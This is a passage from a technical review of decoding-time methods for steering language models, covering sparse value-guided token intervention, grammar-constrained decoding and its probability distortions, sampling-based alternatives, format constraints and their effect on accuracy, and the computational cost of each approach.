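| Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, safety | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS improved Qwen's safety score but lowered its helpfulness score from 1.81 to −9.57. The Llama model's helpfulness hardly changed, perhaps because it was already low without ARGS. When asked how to wrap a present neatly, the unaltered Llama model began by repeating the question twice.

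Reward models are usually trained only on differences between replies to the same prompt, so zero is not a neutral point in these scores and a negative score does not mean that a reply is harmful. The gap of 11.4 is a difference between averages, and a minority of unreadable replies could account for much of it. The same gap between two individual replies would imply near-certainty about which one people would prefer. Hu and colleagues report no perplexity or sample texts for ARGS, so the drop shows that its replies scored worse on one reward model, but not how they were worse.

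Poor values are a more likely explanation for ARGS's drop than intervening at every token, because the trained value models also acted at every token and raised all four scores. The proof by Rashid and colleagues also gives a reason to expect poor values from ARGS.

### Four ways to choose the tokens

SIA adds a gate that decides at each step whether to consult the value model. When the gate is closed, the main model chooses the token by itself. When it is open, the value model scores the ten most likely tokens. Hu and colleagues compared four kinds of gate over a range of thresholds:

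- A random gate opens at a fixed share of tokens.
- A positional gate opens only for the first tokens of a reply.
- An entropy gate opens where the main model spreads its probability widely, or where its entropy has just risen.
- An attention gate opens where the model has been drawing on more distant text, which may mark the start of a new idea.

The gate based on the level of entropy did best on both models and both tasks. The random gate did worse throughout, so intervening less does not by itself explain the benefit. The positional gate was competitive on harmful requests when it opened at few tokens, but did badly on helpfulness. On harmful requests, the entropy gate also opened mostly near the start, where a model commits to refusing or complying. On ordinary requests, it opened more evenly through the reply.

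With the entropy gate, nearly every model scored highest when the value model influenced between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens brought no gain and sometimes lowered the score. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of steering only some tokens, because it includes several such settings but only one that steers every token, and the best of several settings will sometimes score highest by chance.

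Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a second judge to compare dense guidance with SIA. It scored 100 replies per test from 1 to 10, a different scale from the reward model's.

| Model and judge | Safety: unaltered | Safety: dense | Safety: SIA | Helpfulness: unaltered | Helpfulness: dense | Helpfulness: SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reward model | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
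| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-4o | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward model | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Dense guidance does slightly better on safety in five of the six rows, and SIA does better on helpfulness in five. Most of the differences are small, so SIA's main advantage is that it gets similar results with fewer interventions.

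GPT-4o's ratings also showed large gains in safety, but on the two Qwen models they showed much smaller gains in helpfulness than the reward model's ratings did. The reward model that judged the replies belongs to the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may score replies similarly. The same caution applies to the finding that untrained Qwen models, with 20 to 40% of tokens steered, matched or beat their instruction-tuned versions on most tests.

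SIA also allowed stronger guidance. Increasing β made the Qwen models less helpful when Hu and colleagues guided every token, but it could improve the score when they guided fewer tokens.

Entropy is only a rough sign of importance, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The best threshold was usually about 1.0. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the entropy of a choice between two tokens is at most 0.69, so SIA would never intervene in a two-way choice, however important. In the shopping bill, the entropy is 0.63, and SIA would leave the probability of the wrong price at 0.32. Yet it would intervene in a choice among four interchangeable adjectives.

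A gate can vary the strength of an intervention as well as switch it on and off. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also doesn't intervene below an entropy threshold, but above it the intervention gets stronger as entropy rises. For models that describe images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, use a signal more specific to the task. They compare the model's predictions with and without the image and intervene more strongly where the two differ. Most tokens hardly depend on the image, so a constant intervention disturbs many that need no correction.

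### A gate that depends on the guide

In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) look at the guiding model's certainty instead. Their guide is a network of about 4 million parameters from an earlier dense method called MARA. It takes the main model's internal state as input and outputs probabilities for accepting and rejecting a candidate token. If rejection is more likely, the software moves on to the next most likely token, which effectively bans the rejected token for that step.

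Zhu and colleagues found that on most tokens the guide's two probabilities were close to one half, which makes its decision little better than a coin toss. Their method, TUSA, therefore calculates

necessity = (ln 2 − entropy of the guide's two probabilities) × rarity

The first factor measures the guide's confidence, from zero when its probability is evenly split to 0.69 when all of it is on one outcome. Rarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for tokens that appear in fewer documents. TUSA lets the guide decide only if the necessity reaches a threshold, which is a multiple of its average over the previous ten tokens.

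The table shows two hypothetical steps where this gate and an entropy gate disagree. Both use a rarity of 0.8 and a TUSA threshold of 0.05.

| | "To remove the stain, use" | "To clean the sink, mix bleach with" |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probabilities | "vinegar", "lemon", "salt" and "soda", 0.25 each | "ammonia" 0.9, "water" 0.1 |
| Main model's entropy | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| Entropy gate, threshold 1.0 | Open | Closed |
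| Guide's decision on the top token | Accept, probability 0.55 | Reject, probability 0.95 |
| Necessity | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| TUSA's gate | Closed | Open |

At the first step, the entropy gate lets an uncertain guide influence a choice among four harmless options, which probably matters little. At the second, it leaves in place an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. TUSA replaces "ammonia" with "water". But if the guide were confident and wrong, TUSA would let it overrule a correct token that the main model was almost certain of, whereas the entropy gate would prevent this. Which gate is better therefore depends on which model makes more mistakes when it is confident.

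Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with dense MARA on five instruction-tuned models and three sets of safety questions, for 15 comparisons in all. For each, they report the share of replies on which TUSA did better minus the share on which it did worse. TUSA was more helpful in 14 comparisons, by an average of 11.6 percentage points over all 15. It was less harmless in nine, and by 2.1 points on average. It intervened at roughly 30% to 67% of tokens.

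According to the paper's summary, TUSA improves safety preference by up to 15.6%. This figure comes from a measure that counts a win only when a reply is both more helpful and more harmless. In the comparison that produced it, with Mistral-7B-v0.1, TUSA led by 36.2 points on helpfulness but trailed by 5.5 on harmlessness. The results on general questions are more clearly positive, with average gains on both measures in both tests.

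The choice of tokens mattered. A random gate that intervened equally often did worse than TUSA on the combined measure, by an average of 6.0 to 12.2 points on the three sets. When Zhu and colleagues removed the rarity factor in one test, leaving only confidence, the gain over MARA fell from 4.5–11 points, depending on the threshold, to 0–4.5 points. Much of TUSA's benefit therefore seems to come from leaving common words alone. This is risky because "not" is very common and can reverse the meaning of an instruction. Zhu and colleagues reply that high confidence can make up for low rarity, but its effect is limited because confidence cannot exceed 0.69.

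Experiments on activations, the numbers inside the network, also support intervening at fewer tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at a random half of the tokens. This kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity they got from steering every token. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens, and on both models the best steering strength was higher when they steered fewer tokens. The same group's later *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compared gates for choosing which tokens to steer on Gemma. The model's perplexity on ordinary instructions was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with steering at every token. With half the tokens steered, it was 30.2 for a random choice and 23.9 for the best gate, which favours tokens whose activations are far from the target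 behaviour, especially when those of recent tokens were too. An entropy gate borrowed from SIA scored 28.1, little better than the random choice, and changed behaviour much less than the best gate when only a few tokens could be steered. The test left out SIA's value model, so it does not contradict the results above, but it suggests that entropy is not the best signal for every kind of intervention.

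### The case for acting at every token

The toy model with A, B and C also shows when a gate would be a mistake. Without guidance, the model writes C a third of the time, so it has only a 1.7% chance of avoiding C for ten steps. A gate would also be a mistake for any other condition that a single token can violate, such as a ban on a word or a strict data format. These conditions need no forecast, because a program can check directly whether a token breaks the rule.

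Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in the values do not build up as the text gets longer if the estimates are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward. The model is then steered toward a slightly wrong goal, but the same one throughout. In the toy example, the estimates were inconsistent because they rose after each A and later estimates did not justify the rise.

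Guidance at every token can also work if the reward model is trained better. Rashid and colleagues trained theirs on unfinished texts as well as complete ones, assuming that the beginning of a preferred reply is better than the beginning of a rejected one. In their tests, applying it at every token worked better than ARGS and almost as well as fine-tuning the language model itself.

Safety is the strongest practical reason to intervene often. A model can give a wrong token high probability, as in the bleach example, and an entropy gate will then not intervene to correct it. In both the SIA and TUSA experiments, dense guidance was often slightly safer. The added safety may justify some loss of helpfulness in a system that must avoid harmful replies.

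Neither study tested dense guidance with a plausibility constraint, which would help settle the matter. The constraint would leave "orn" after "unic" alone without a gate, but still allow a correction in the shopping bill, where SIA's gate would stay closed. SIA instead keeps ten candidates at every step where it intervenes, as does the dense version it was tested against. Some of the benefit credited to choosing important tokens may therefore come from leaving near-certain ones unchanged.

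## How does biasing single tokens differ from choosing among whole outputs?

A method that biases single tokens must choose each one before the rest of the text exists, while a whole-output method can evaluate the finished text. The difference is easiest to measure when the text must follow a grammar, such as the rules of JSON (a common data format) or SQL (a language for querying databases), because a program can check whether a text is valid. Banning every invalid token keeps the text valid but can make some valid texts far too likely. Whole-output methods avoid this error by generating more text than they keep. A bias can also avoid it, but only if it reflects each token's chance of leading to a valid ending.

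### Banning every token that breaks a grammar

In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser reads the text so far and determines which tokens could come next in a valid text. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the model can only choose from the rest. The parser updates the set of allowed tokens at every step, so a closing bracket can be allowed at one point and banned at another.

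Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, explain that enforcing a grammar token by token is hard because a model's tokens don't always match the parser's units, such as keywords, names and numbers. A token can hold a fragment of one unit or stretch across several. Their software therefore builds a table in advance, listing the units that each token could complete or begin. They also found bugs in existing tools, some of which banned tokens that the grammar allows.

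### Seventeen valid strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that even correct bans distort the probabilities. A model writes strings of five tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so a method that only removed the invalid strings would give each one a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

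Banning invalid tokens step by step gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so the software bans neither at the first step, and the model picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the software bans 1 at each of the remaining four steps, which leaves 00000 as the only possible result. That string therefore has a probability of 1/2. After a 1, the software bans nothing, and each of the other 16 strings keeps its original probability of 1/32.

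The extra probability comes from rescaling. Each of the four bans removes half the probability, and softmax then doubles what is left. The four doublings multiply the probability of 00000 by 16, and no other string becomes more likely.

### The missing factor

The software could have corrected this at the first step by accounting for how often each token leads to a valid ending. After a 0, the unaltered model has only a 1/16 probability of writing the four more 0s needed for a valid ending, whereas every ending is valid after a 1.

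| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Correct probability | Probability with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

The same correction applies to any grammar. Let h be the chance that the unaltered model will produce a valid text from a given point. This is the soft value for a reward whose exponential is 1 for a valid text and 0 for any other, so the ideal bias on a token is the logarithm of h after that token. In the example, it is enough to add a bias of ln(1/16), or about −2.8, to the token 0 at the first step.

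*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that bans alone give the correct probabilities at a step only if all the allowed tokens have the same chance of leading to a valid ending. Otherwise, the KL divergence from the correct distribution at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest. For the 17 strings, this limit is 2.8 and the actual divergence is 0.75.

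They also give an example in which bans make a text much more common even though the model would almost never finish it unaided. The grammar accepts only "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then stops in 10% of those cases. It starts with "b" 40% of the time but follows it with "a" in only 1% of those cases. About 6% of the valid texts that the model writes without bans are "ba", compared with 40% with bans, because the software then allows only "a" after "b".

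### Judging finished texts

Rejection sampling produces the correct distribution without estimating h. The model writes a complete text with no bans, a program checks it, and if the text is invalid, the model starts again. The valid texts keep their original proportions, so each of the 17 strings comes up 1/17 of the time.

The method needs many attempts when valid texts are rare. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the average number of attempts is one divided by the share of texts that are valid. For the 17 strings, that is 32/17, or about 1.9. If each token of a 500-token text has a 1% chance of breaking the grammar, only about 0.7% of texts are valid, and the average is about 150 attempts.

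ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), a 2024 method, learns from the rejected texts. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it starts with estimates of h that are too high and lowers them as it finds invalid prefixes. Suppose it finds in turn that 01, 001, 0001 and 00001 are dead ends, and subtracts the probability of each. The probability of starting with 0 then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and then the correct value, 1/17. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp has to find each error before it can subtract it. The number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text, so when errors are common ASAp can be about as slow as rejection sampling.

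Best-of-N limits computation by generating a fixed number of texts and keeping the one that a program or a reward model scores highest. If the score is only "valid" or "invalid" and the software picks at random among the valid texts, the result has the same distribution as rejection sampling, except that sometimes there is no valid text to pick. This happens 5% of the time with four attempts at the 17 strings, and 90% of the time with 16 attempts at the 500-token text.

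With a graded score, best-of-N gives a different distribution from the KL-regularized optimum. If a text scores higher than a fraction F of the model's texts, best-of-N makes it N × F^(N−1) times as likely, ignoring ties. With N at 16, the very best texts become 16 times as likely and a text of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so the size of a difference in score doesn't matter. The KL-regularized optimum weights each text by e^(reward/τ), so a larger difference in score changes the texts' relative probabilities more.

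Best-of-N can't make any text more than N times as likely, and its KL divergence from the unaltered model is only ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16. It only returns texts that the model wrote by itself, so it rarely produces the kind of gibberish that a strong bias can. The N-fold limit also means it can't supply what the model hardly ever writes, although the N texts could also come from a model under sparse guidance. If the scores contain errors, a larger N makes it more likely that the winning text's score is too high.

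Loula and colleagues object that choosing among whole outputs fails to use information that is available early. If the first line of a program contains a fatal error, the model still writes the rest before the software discards the program.

### Reweighting partial texts

Importance sampling keeps the bans but corrects for them afterwards. The model writes several texts with the bans in place, and the software weights each text by the product, over all steps, of the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. In the 17-string example, 00000 has a weight of 1 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and every other string has a weight of 1. Out of 1,000 strings, about 500 are 00000, with a total weight of about 31, and the other 500 have a total weight of 500. The weighted share of 00000 is 31/531, or about 1/17.

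Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies these weights while the texts are still unfinished. In the version by Loula and colleagues:

1. The software starts several texts at once, all with the same weight.
2. The model adds one token to each, with bans in place.
3. The software multiplies each text's weight by the probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step.
4. It also adjusts the weights using checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running part of a program on test data.
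5. When the weights become very uneven, it draws a new set of texts in proportion to them, which copies the promising ones and drops the others.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until every text is complete.

Strings that start with 0 lose half their weight at each later step, so most of them disappear before they are finished. Like importance sampling, SMC approximates the distribution that rejection sampling produces, and the approximation improves as the number of texts grows.

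Loula and colleagues tested SMC on writing Python for data science, writing SQL, inferring goals and designing molecules. It let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size. It also outperformed methods that apply constraints only to finished texts, even though those methods used five to ten times as many texts. The weights in step 3 contributed to the improvement. The methods whose output came closest to the correct distribution also did best on the tasks.

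SMC has trouble when nothing distinguishes a good text from a bad one until the last few tokens, because it may already have dropped the good one. If it is running only a few texts, they can all end up sharing the same beginning. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) reports that SMC with ten texts did worse on one task than greedy decoding with bans.

A second problem with every method in this group is that they aim to reproduce the model's own preferences among valid texts, and those preferences can be poor. Tuccio and colleagues give the example of a model that would otherwise write "great" or "huge" where the grammar allows neither. Among the unlikely tokens that remain, it picks "real" and ends up with "real disaster", when the right output was "major success". They address this by training the model further, rewarding outputs that are likely given the input and that let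 the model reconstruct it. After this training, greedy decoding with bans scored 9.8 points higher on average across three tasks, with no extra computation during generation.

### Learning the missing factor

SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates h and adds its logarithm to the logits. It uses three pieces of information, all of which the grammar software already has:

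- the parser state, which summarises the structure of the text so far
- the lexer state, which tracks progress within an unfinished unit
- the candidate token

The paper's example is the formula "(bvand s t)", from a language for describing operations on strings of bits. When the model has written "(bv", the parser has processed only the opening bracket, but the lexer state limits the unfinished word to bvand, bvlshr or bvor.

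To train SHIM for a grammar, Özgü and colleagues have the model write 1,000 texts without bans. They label every token by whether its whole text was valid, then fit a small model to predict the label from the three inputs. This takes at most five minutes once the texts exist. With the 17 strings, about 500 of the 1,000 texts would start with 0, and about 31 of those would be 00000, so the estimate of h after a first 0 would be close to the correct value of 1/16.

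They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 14 grammars for bit-string formulas. The table gives the average KL divergence between each method's distribution and the correct one, and the average time per text.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Bans alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
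| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

With all three inputs, SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than with bans alone and about ten times lower than ASAp's. ASAp did worse than plain bans because Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar. More samples would have brought it closer to the correct distribution but made it slower. The logistic regression was even faster than bans alone, probably because it steers the model away from beginnings that force a long ending.

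The difference in speed was larger on SQL. ASAp took about 20 times as long as bans alone, while every version of SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to generate a single text.

The last row of the table amounts to a fixed list of biases added to the bans, because each token gets the same correction wherever the grammar allows it. This version did better than bans alone on seven grammars and worse on the other seven. It did worst on an SQL query for a database with the near-identical column names Num_of_Audience and NumOfAudience, where it raised the divergence from 0.08 to 1.99. Logistic regression with all three inputs lowered the divergence to 0.03.

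A token-level bias can therefore come close to a whole-output target if it depends on the right features of the prefix. In principle it can match the target exactly, but the ideal bias is hard to calculate. For a grammar, a few facts about the prefix contain most of the relevant information. There is no equally simple way to tell whether a half-finished proof will reach the right conclusion, so value-guided methods use a second model that takes the whole prefix as input.

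SHIM is still an approximation, since the model may continue two texts differently even if their parser and lexer states match. Özgü and colleagues tried only four SQL queries, and bans alone came closer than SHIM to the correct distribution on the one that combined two tables. Their measure covers only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the model, so it may miss some of the unlikely texts that bans promote. They don't report whether SHIM's formulas and queries were correct more often.

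### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Software that uses language models often requires replies in JSON, and researchers disagree about whether this lowers accuracy. Part of the disagreement comes from not separating the effect of requesting the format in the prompt from the effect of banning tokens that would break it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with token bans. They tested six open-weight models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Accuracy averaged 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when bans also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. The bans raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56% to 92% but did not improve the reasoning. Formatted replies also tended to be shorter, which suggests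 that the models skipped steps. When the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two.

Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but one of them lost much more when bans were added. On mathematics problems in XML, gpt-5.4-nano scored 3 points below its free-form accuracy without bans and 59 points below it with bans. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older gpt-5-nano did not have this problem, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output covered only JSON.

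In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. In his tests, requesting JSON lowered scores only a little, while the bans lowered them by between 1.2 and 25.3 points, depending on the model. Because the effect varied so much between models, both conclusions could be correct for the models tested.

The effect of requesting a format also depends on how much the format demands. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked for JSON in the prompt, without banning any tokens, on difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with JSON (88.7%) as with free-form answers (89.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same Haiku model, but Fan's prompt was far more demanding, with separate fields for the known values, the approach, every step and its verification. Many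 of Haiku's replies also ran into the length limit, though GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a limit four times as high. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered 80 to 87% of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely before producing the JSON.

Earlier results are just as mixed. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid schema can lead a small model to produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", and Fan reports that strict enforcement in that study lowered scores by up to 8.7 points. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 settings.

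In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues replied to critics of bans with a proof in *Constrained Decoding*. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the right answer, bans can never make that answer less likely, because they only raise the probabilities of the tokens that remain. The 17 strings are consistent with this. Each of the 16 strings that start with 1 has a probability of 1/32 with or without bans, but rejection sampling would give each one 1/17, nearly twice as much. So even when bans make an answer no less likely than it is under the unaltered model, they can still leave it much less likely than a correct whole-output method would.

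The proof covers only a final answer that follows fixed reasoning. If the reasoning also has to fit inside the JSON, bans can change the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the effect could then go either way. Their scoring also favours bans more than that of Lee and colleagues, because it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues try to find the answer even when the format is broken.

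Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, from bans that contain information about the answer. In one task the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the grammar accepted only four-letter answers. When a second model extracted the answers from the same free-form reasoning, this rule raised accuracy for all six models tested, for instance from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, similarly restricted SQL queries to column names that exist in the database. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100% on their test set.

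Restricting a model to a fixed set of answers can also do harm, even when the right answer is in the set. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models a request and a list of ten tools, such as a weather service. The model had to name the right tool, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. Lee compared free replies with replies restricted to one line containing a tool name or "None", in English and Korean. The restriction made all the models better at choosing a tool when one fitted. But in four of the six combinations of model and language, they became significantly worse at recognising when none did, by as much as 29.5 points.

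Scores sometimes fell because of the one-line limit rather than the bans. For the smallest model in Korean, the limit alone lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the bans raised it by 19.5. Even this gain came mostly from fixing the format. Across all the models, the bans turned 698 wrong replies into a correct "None", and 545 of those had originally contained no readable answer.

Janghoon Lee also measured how much probability the model assigned to banned tokens at the start of its reply. Up to about 48%, this probability was unrelated to how much harm the bans did, but above that level the harm rose steeply. This may explain why Loula and colleagues gained accuracy by correcting for bans in code and molecules, while Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick expect such corrections to help little with JSON. A model that already follows the format assigns little probability to banned tokens,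 which leaves little to correct. Janghoon Lee did not test whether a correction helps above the 48% level.

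## What does each method cost to run, and how is lost quality measured?

Adding a bias to every token's score takes less than 0.001% of the arithmetic needed to run the model. Running a second model at every step takes much more computation, and in recent tests it made generation roughly two to five times slower. Lost quality is harder to measure than speed, because perplexity, benchmark scores and ratings from model judges can each improve while the text gets worse.

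### Counting operations

The model runs one forward pass for each new token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts two operations per parameter in each pass, so a model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token. Adding a bias to all 128,256 logits of Llama 3.1 takes one addition per logit, about 125,000 times fewer operations than the forward pass.

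The table gives the same count for the other methods. The figures are for a short prompt and for models that store their calculations for earlier tokens instead of repeating them. Every model has 8 billion parameters unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Billions of operations per token of final text |
|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 16 |
| Bias on the whole vocabulary | 16.0001 |
| Second model with 1 billion parameters | 18 |
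| Second model of the same size | 32 |
| Expert and anti-expert of the same size | 48 |
| Value model scoring ten candidates at every token | 176 |
| Value model scoring ten candidates at 20% of tokens | 61 |
| Backtracking that discards 200 tokens for every 500 it keeps | 22 |
| Best of 16, checked by a program | 256 |
| Best of 16, scored by a reward model | 512 |

Scoring at only 20% of tokens does not reduce the overhead quite in proportion, because the value model still has to process the tokens it does not score. The backtracking method in the table slows generation less than the Antislop Sampler, which reduced throughput by 69 to 96%.

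### Latency and total computation

A method that doubles the operations does not always double the waiting time. For each forward pass, the processor also has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can do this while it calculates. Erdil's simplest formula, for short texts on one processor, therefore takes the longer of the two times:

time per token = max(size of weights / memory speed, 2 × parameters × requests / arithmetic speed)

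An H100 graphics processor reads about 3.35 trillion bytes and performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 billion bytes of an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request, so it can process about 295 requests in one batch before arithmetic becomes the limit.

Best-of-N uses this spare capacity. In the watermark study, Verma points out that generating two texts doubles the computation but adds only modest latency, because both texts run in the same batch and share the stored calculations for the prompt. A reward model then reads each finished text in one pass. On a busy server, however, the extra texts take capacity from other users, which lowers throughput.

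With a second model, the software has another set of weights to read and cannot choose the next token until both models have finished. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) measured contrastive decoding on Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-0.6B as the second model. The smaller model adds about 35% to the operations, but the time for 500 MATH problems doubled, from 634 to 1,273 seconds, and accuracy fell from 12.6% to 11.4%.

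Scoring several candidates is slower still. In *Length Value Model* (2026), running a value model at every step multiplied latency by 4.55. Skipping it wherever the main model's entropy was below 0.5 meant it ran at only 19.5% of steps, and latency was then 1.90 times normal. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes logits from different models to make replies safer, took 16.9 seconds per reply with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, versus 3.3 seconds without it. A faster setting kept about 80% of the safety and took about twice the normal time.

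The amount of computation also depends on the scoring model's software. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) scores candidate passages at points such as sentence ends, and compares reprocessing the whole text with continuing from stored calculations. Suppose a 1,000-token reply to a 200-token prompt has 50 such points, with five candidates at each. A scorer that starts again for each candidate processes about 177,500 tokens, while one that continues from stored calculations processes 5,200.

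### Memory and preparation

A separate second model needs memory for its own weights. In the Qwen3 test, memory use rose from 4.8 to 8.4 gigabytes. Running one model under two prompts avoids most of that increase but still requires two passes per token. Best-of-N needs no second copy of the main model, but it has to store intermediate results for every unfinished text. For Llama 3.1 8B, these take about 0.13 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for 16 texts of 1,000 tokens.

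A fixed list takes almost no computation to apply, but learning one can take a lot. Cohen and colleagues collected 64 texts per training problem, so 1,000 problems require 64,000 texts. If the list is then used for a million replies of similar length, collecting those texts adds about 6% to the computation needed for generation, thousands of times more than applying the biases does. SHIM needs 1,000 texts for each grammar, and SIA's value model needed about 117,000 scored responses and a training run. A hand-written list or a prompt needs no training, but someone still has to test it.

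### Batching and speculative decoding

Engines that serve many users change the logits of a whole batch at once. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the engine skips this stage only when no request in the batch needs it. The page recommends handling all the requests in one operation instead of looping over them, because slow custom code can delay everyone in the batch. vLLM loads custom code only at startup, so users cannot send new code with a request. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, SGLang, another open-source engine, accepts custom code with a request, but only if the operator has enabled the feature.

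Custom code can slow generation far more if it rules out speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. Ruiz (2026), in *Up to 3.55x Faster*, measured speedups of up to 3.55 times on a coding test after adding the technique to vLLM. An incompatible intervention loses that speedup even if it needs little arithmetic itself.

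A fixed list should be easy to combine with speculative decoding, because the same biases apply to every draft token. For a rule that depends on earlier text, the software has to work out what precedes each draft token, including other draft tokens that the main model may reject. vLLM's penalty on repeated sequences is one such rule, and it does not work with speculative decoding. Grammar constraints also depend on earlier text, but NVIDIA's *Combining Guided Decoding and Speculative Decoding* describes an engine that supports them together with draft models.

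Even a compatible bias can reduce the speedup if it applies only to the main model, because the two models then agree less often. After "So long and thanks for", a bias of 1 on "your" moves 0.17 of the probability to that token. If the draft model matched the unbiased main model perfectly, the biased main model would accept its proposal 83% of the time at that step.

The speedup also shrinks on busy servers. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) explains that with B requests and K draft tokens each, the main model checks B × K tokens per step, and that as this number grows, the checking eventually takes more time than drafting saves. In the H100 example, 37 requests with eight draft tokens each are enough to reach the arithmetic limit.

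Grammar constraints now slow generation less than they used to. In Luv Verma's test of vLLM 0.23, a JSON constraint reduced throughput by 5 to 21%, while Verma had expected it to fall by at least half. With eight requests at a time, Qwen3-8B fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063. The slowdown is probably smaller because the software now prepares the list of allowed tokens while the network is running, though Verma did not measure this directly.

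### What perplexity misses

Repetition lowers perplexity because the earlier copy makes the next one easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 20, and the model then writes the same answer three more times. If each repeated token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text improves to 2.3, even though the copies add no information.

*Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found the same effect when it repeated real passages two, three and four times. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also found it when steering models through their activations. Llama 3.1 8B assigned low perplexity to highly repetitive, incoherent answers, and the paper considers its perplexity results not particularly meaningful.

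Good text can also have high perplexity, because an exact technical term or an original image may be as improbable as a nonsense token. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so if one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, perplexity rises by 13% in a 50-token text but only about 1% in a 500-token text, whether the new token is a good choice or a bad one. This averaging may help explain why perplexity was a poor guide to the flaws in watermarked medical answers, where one invented drug name can spoil a long explanation.

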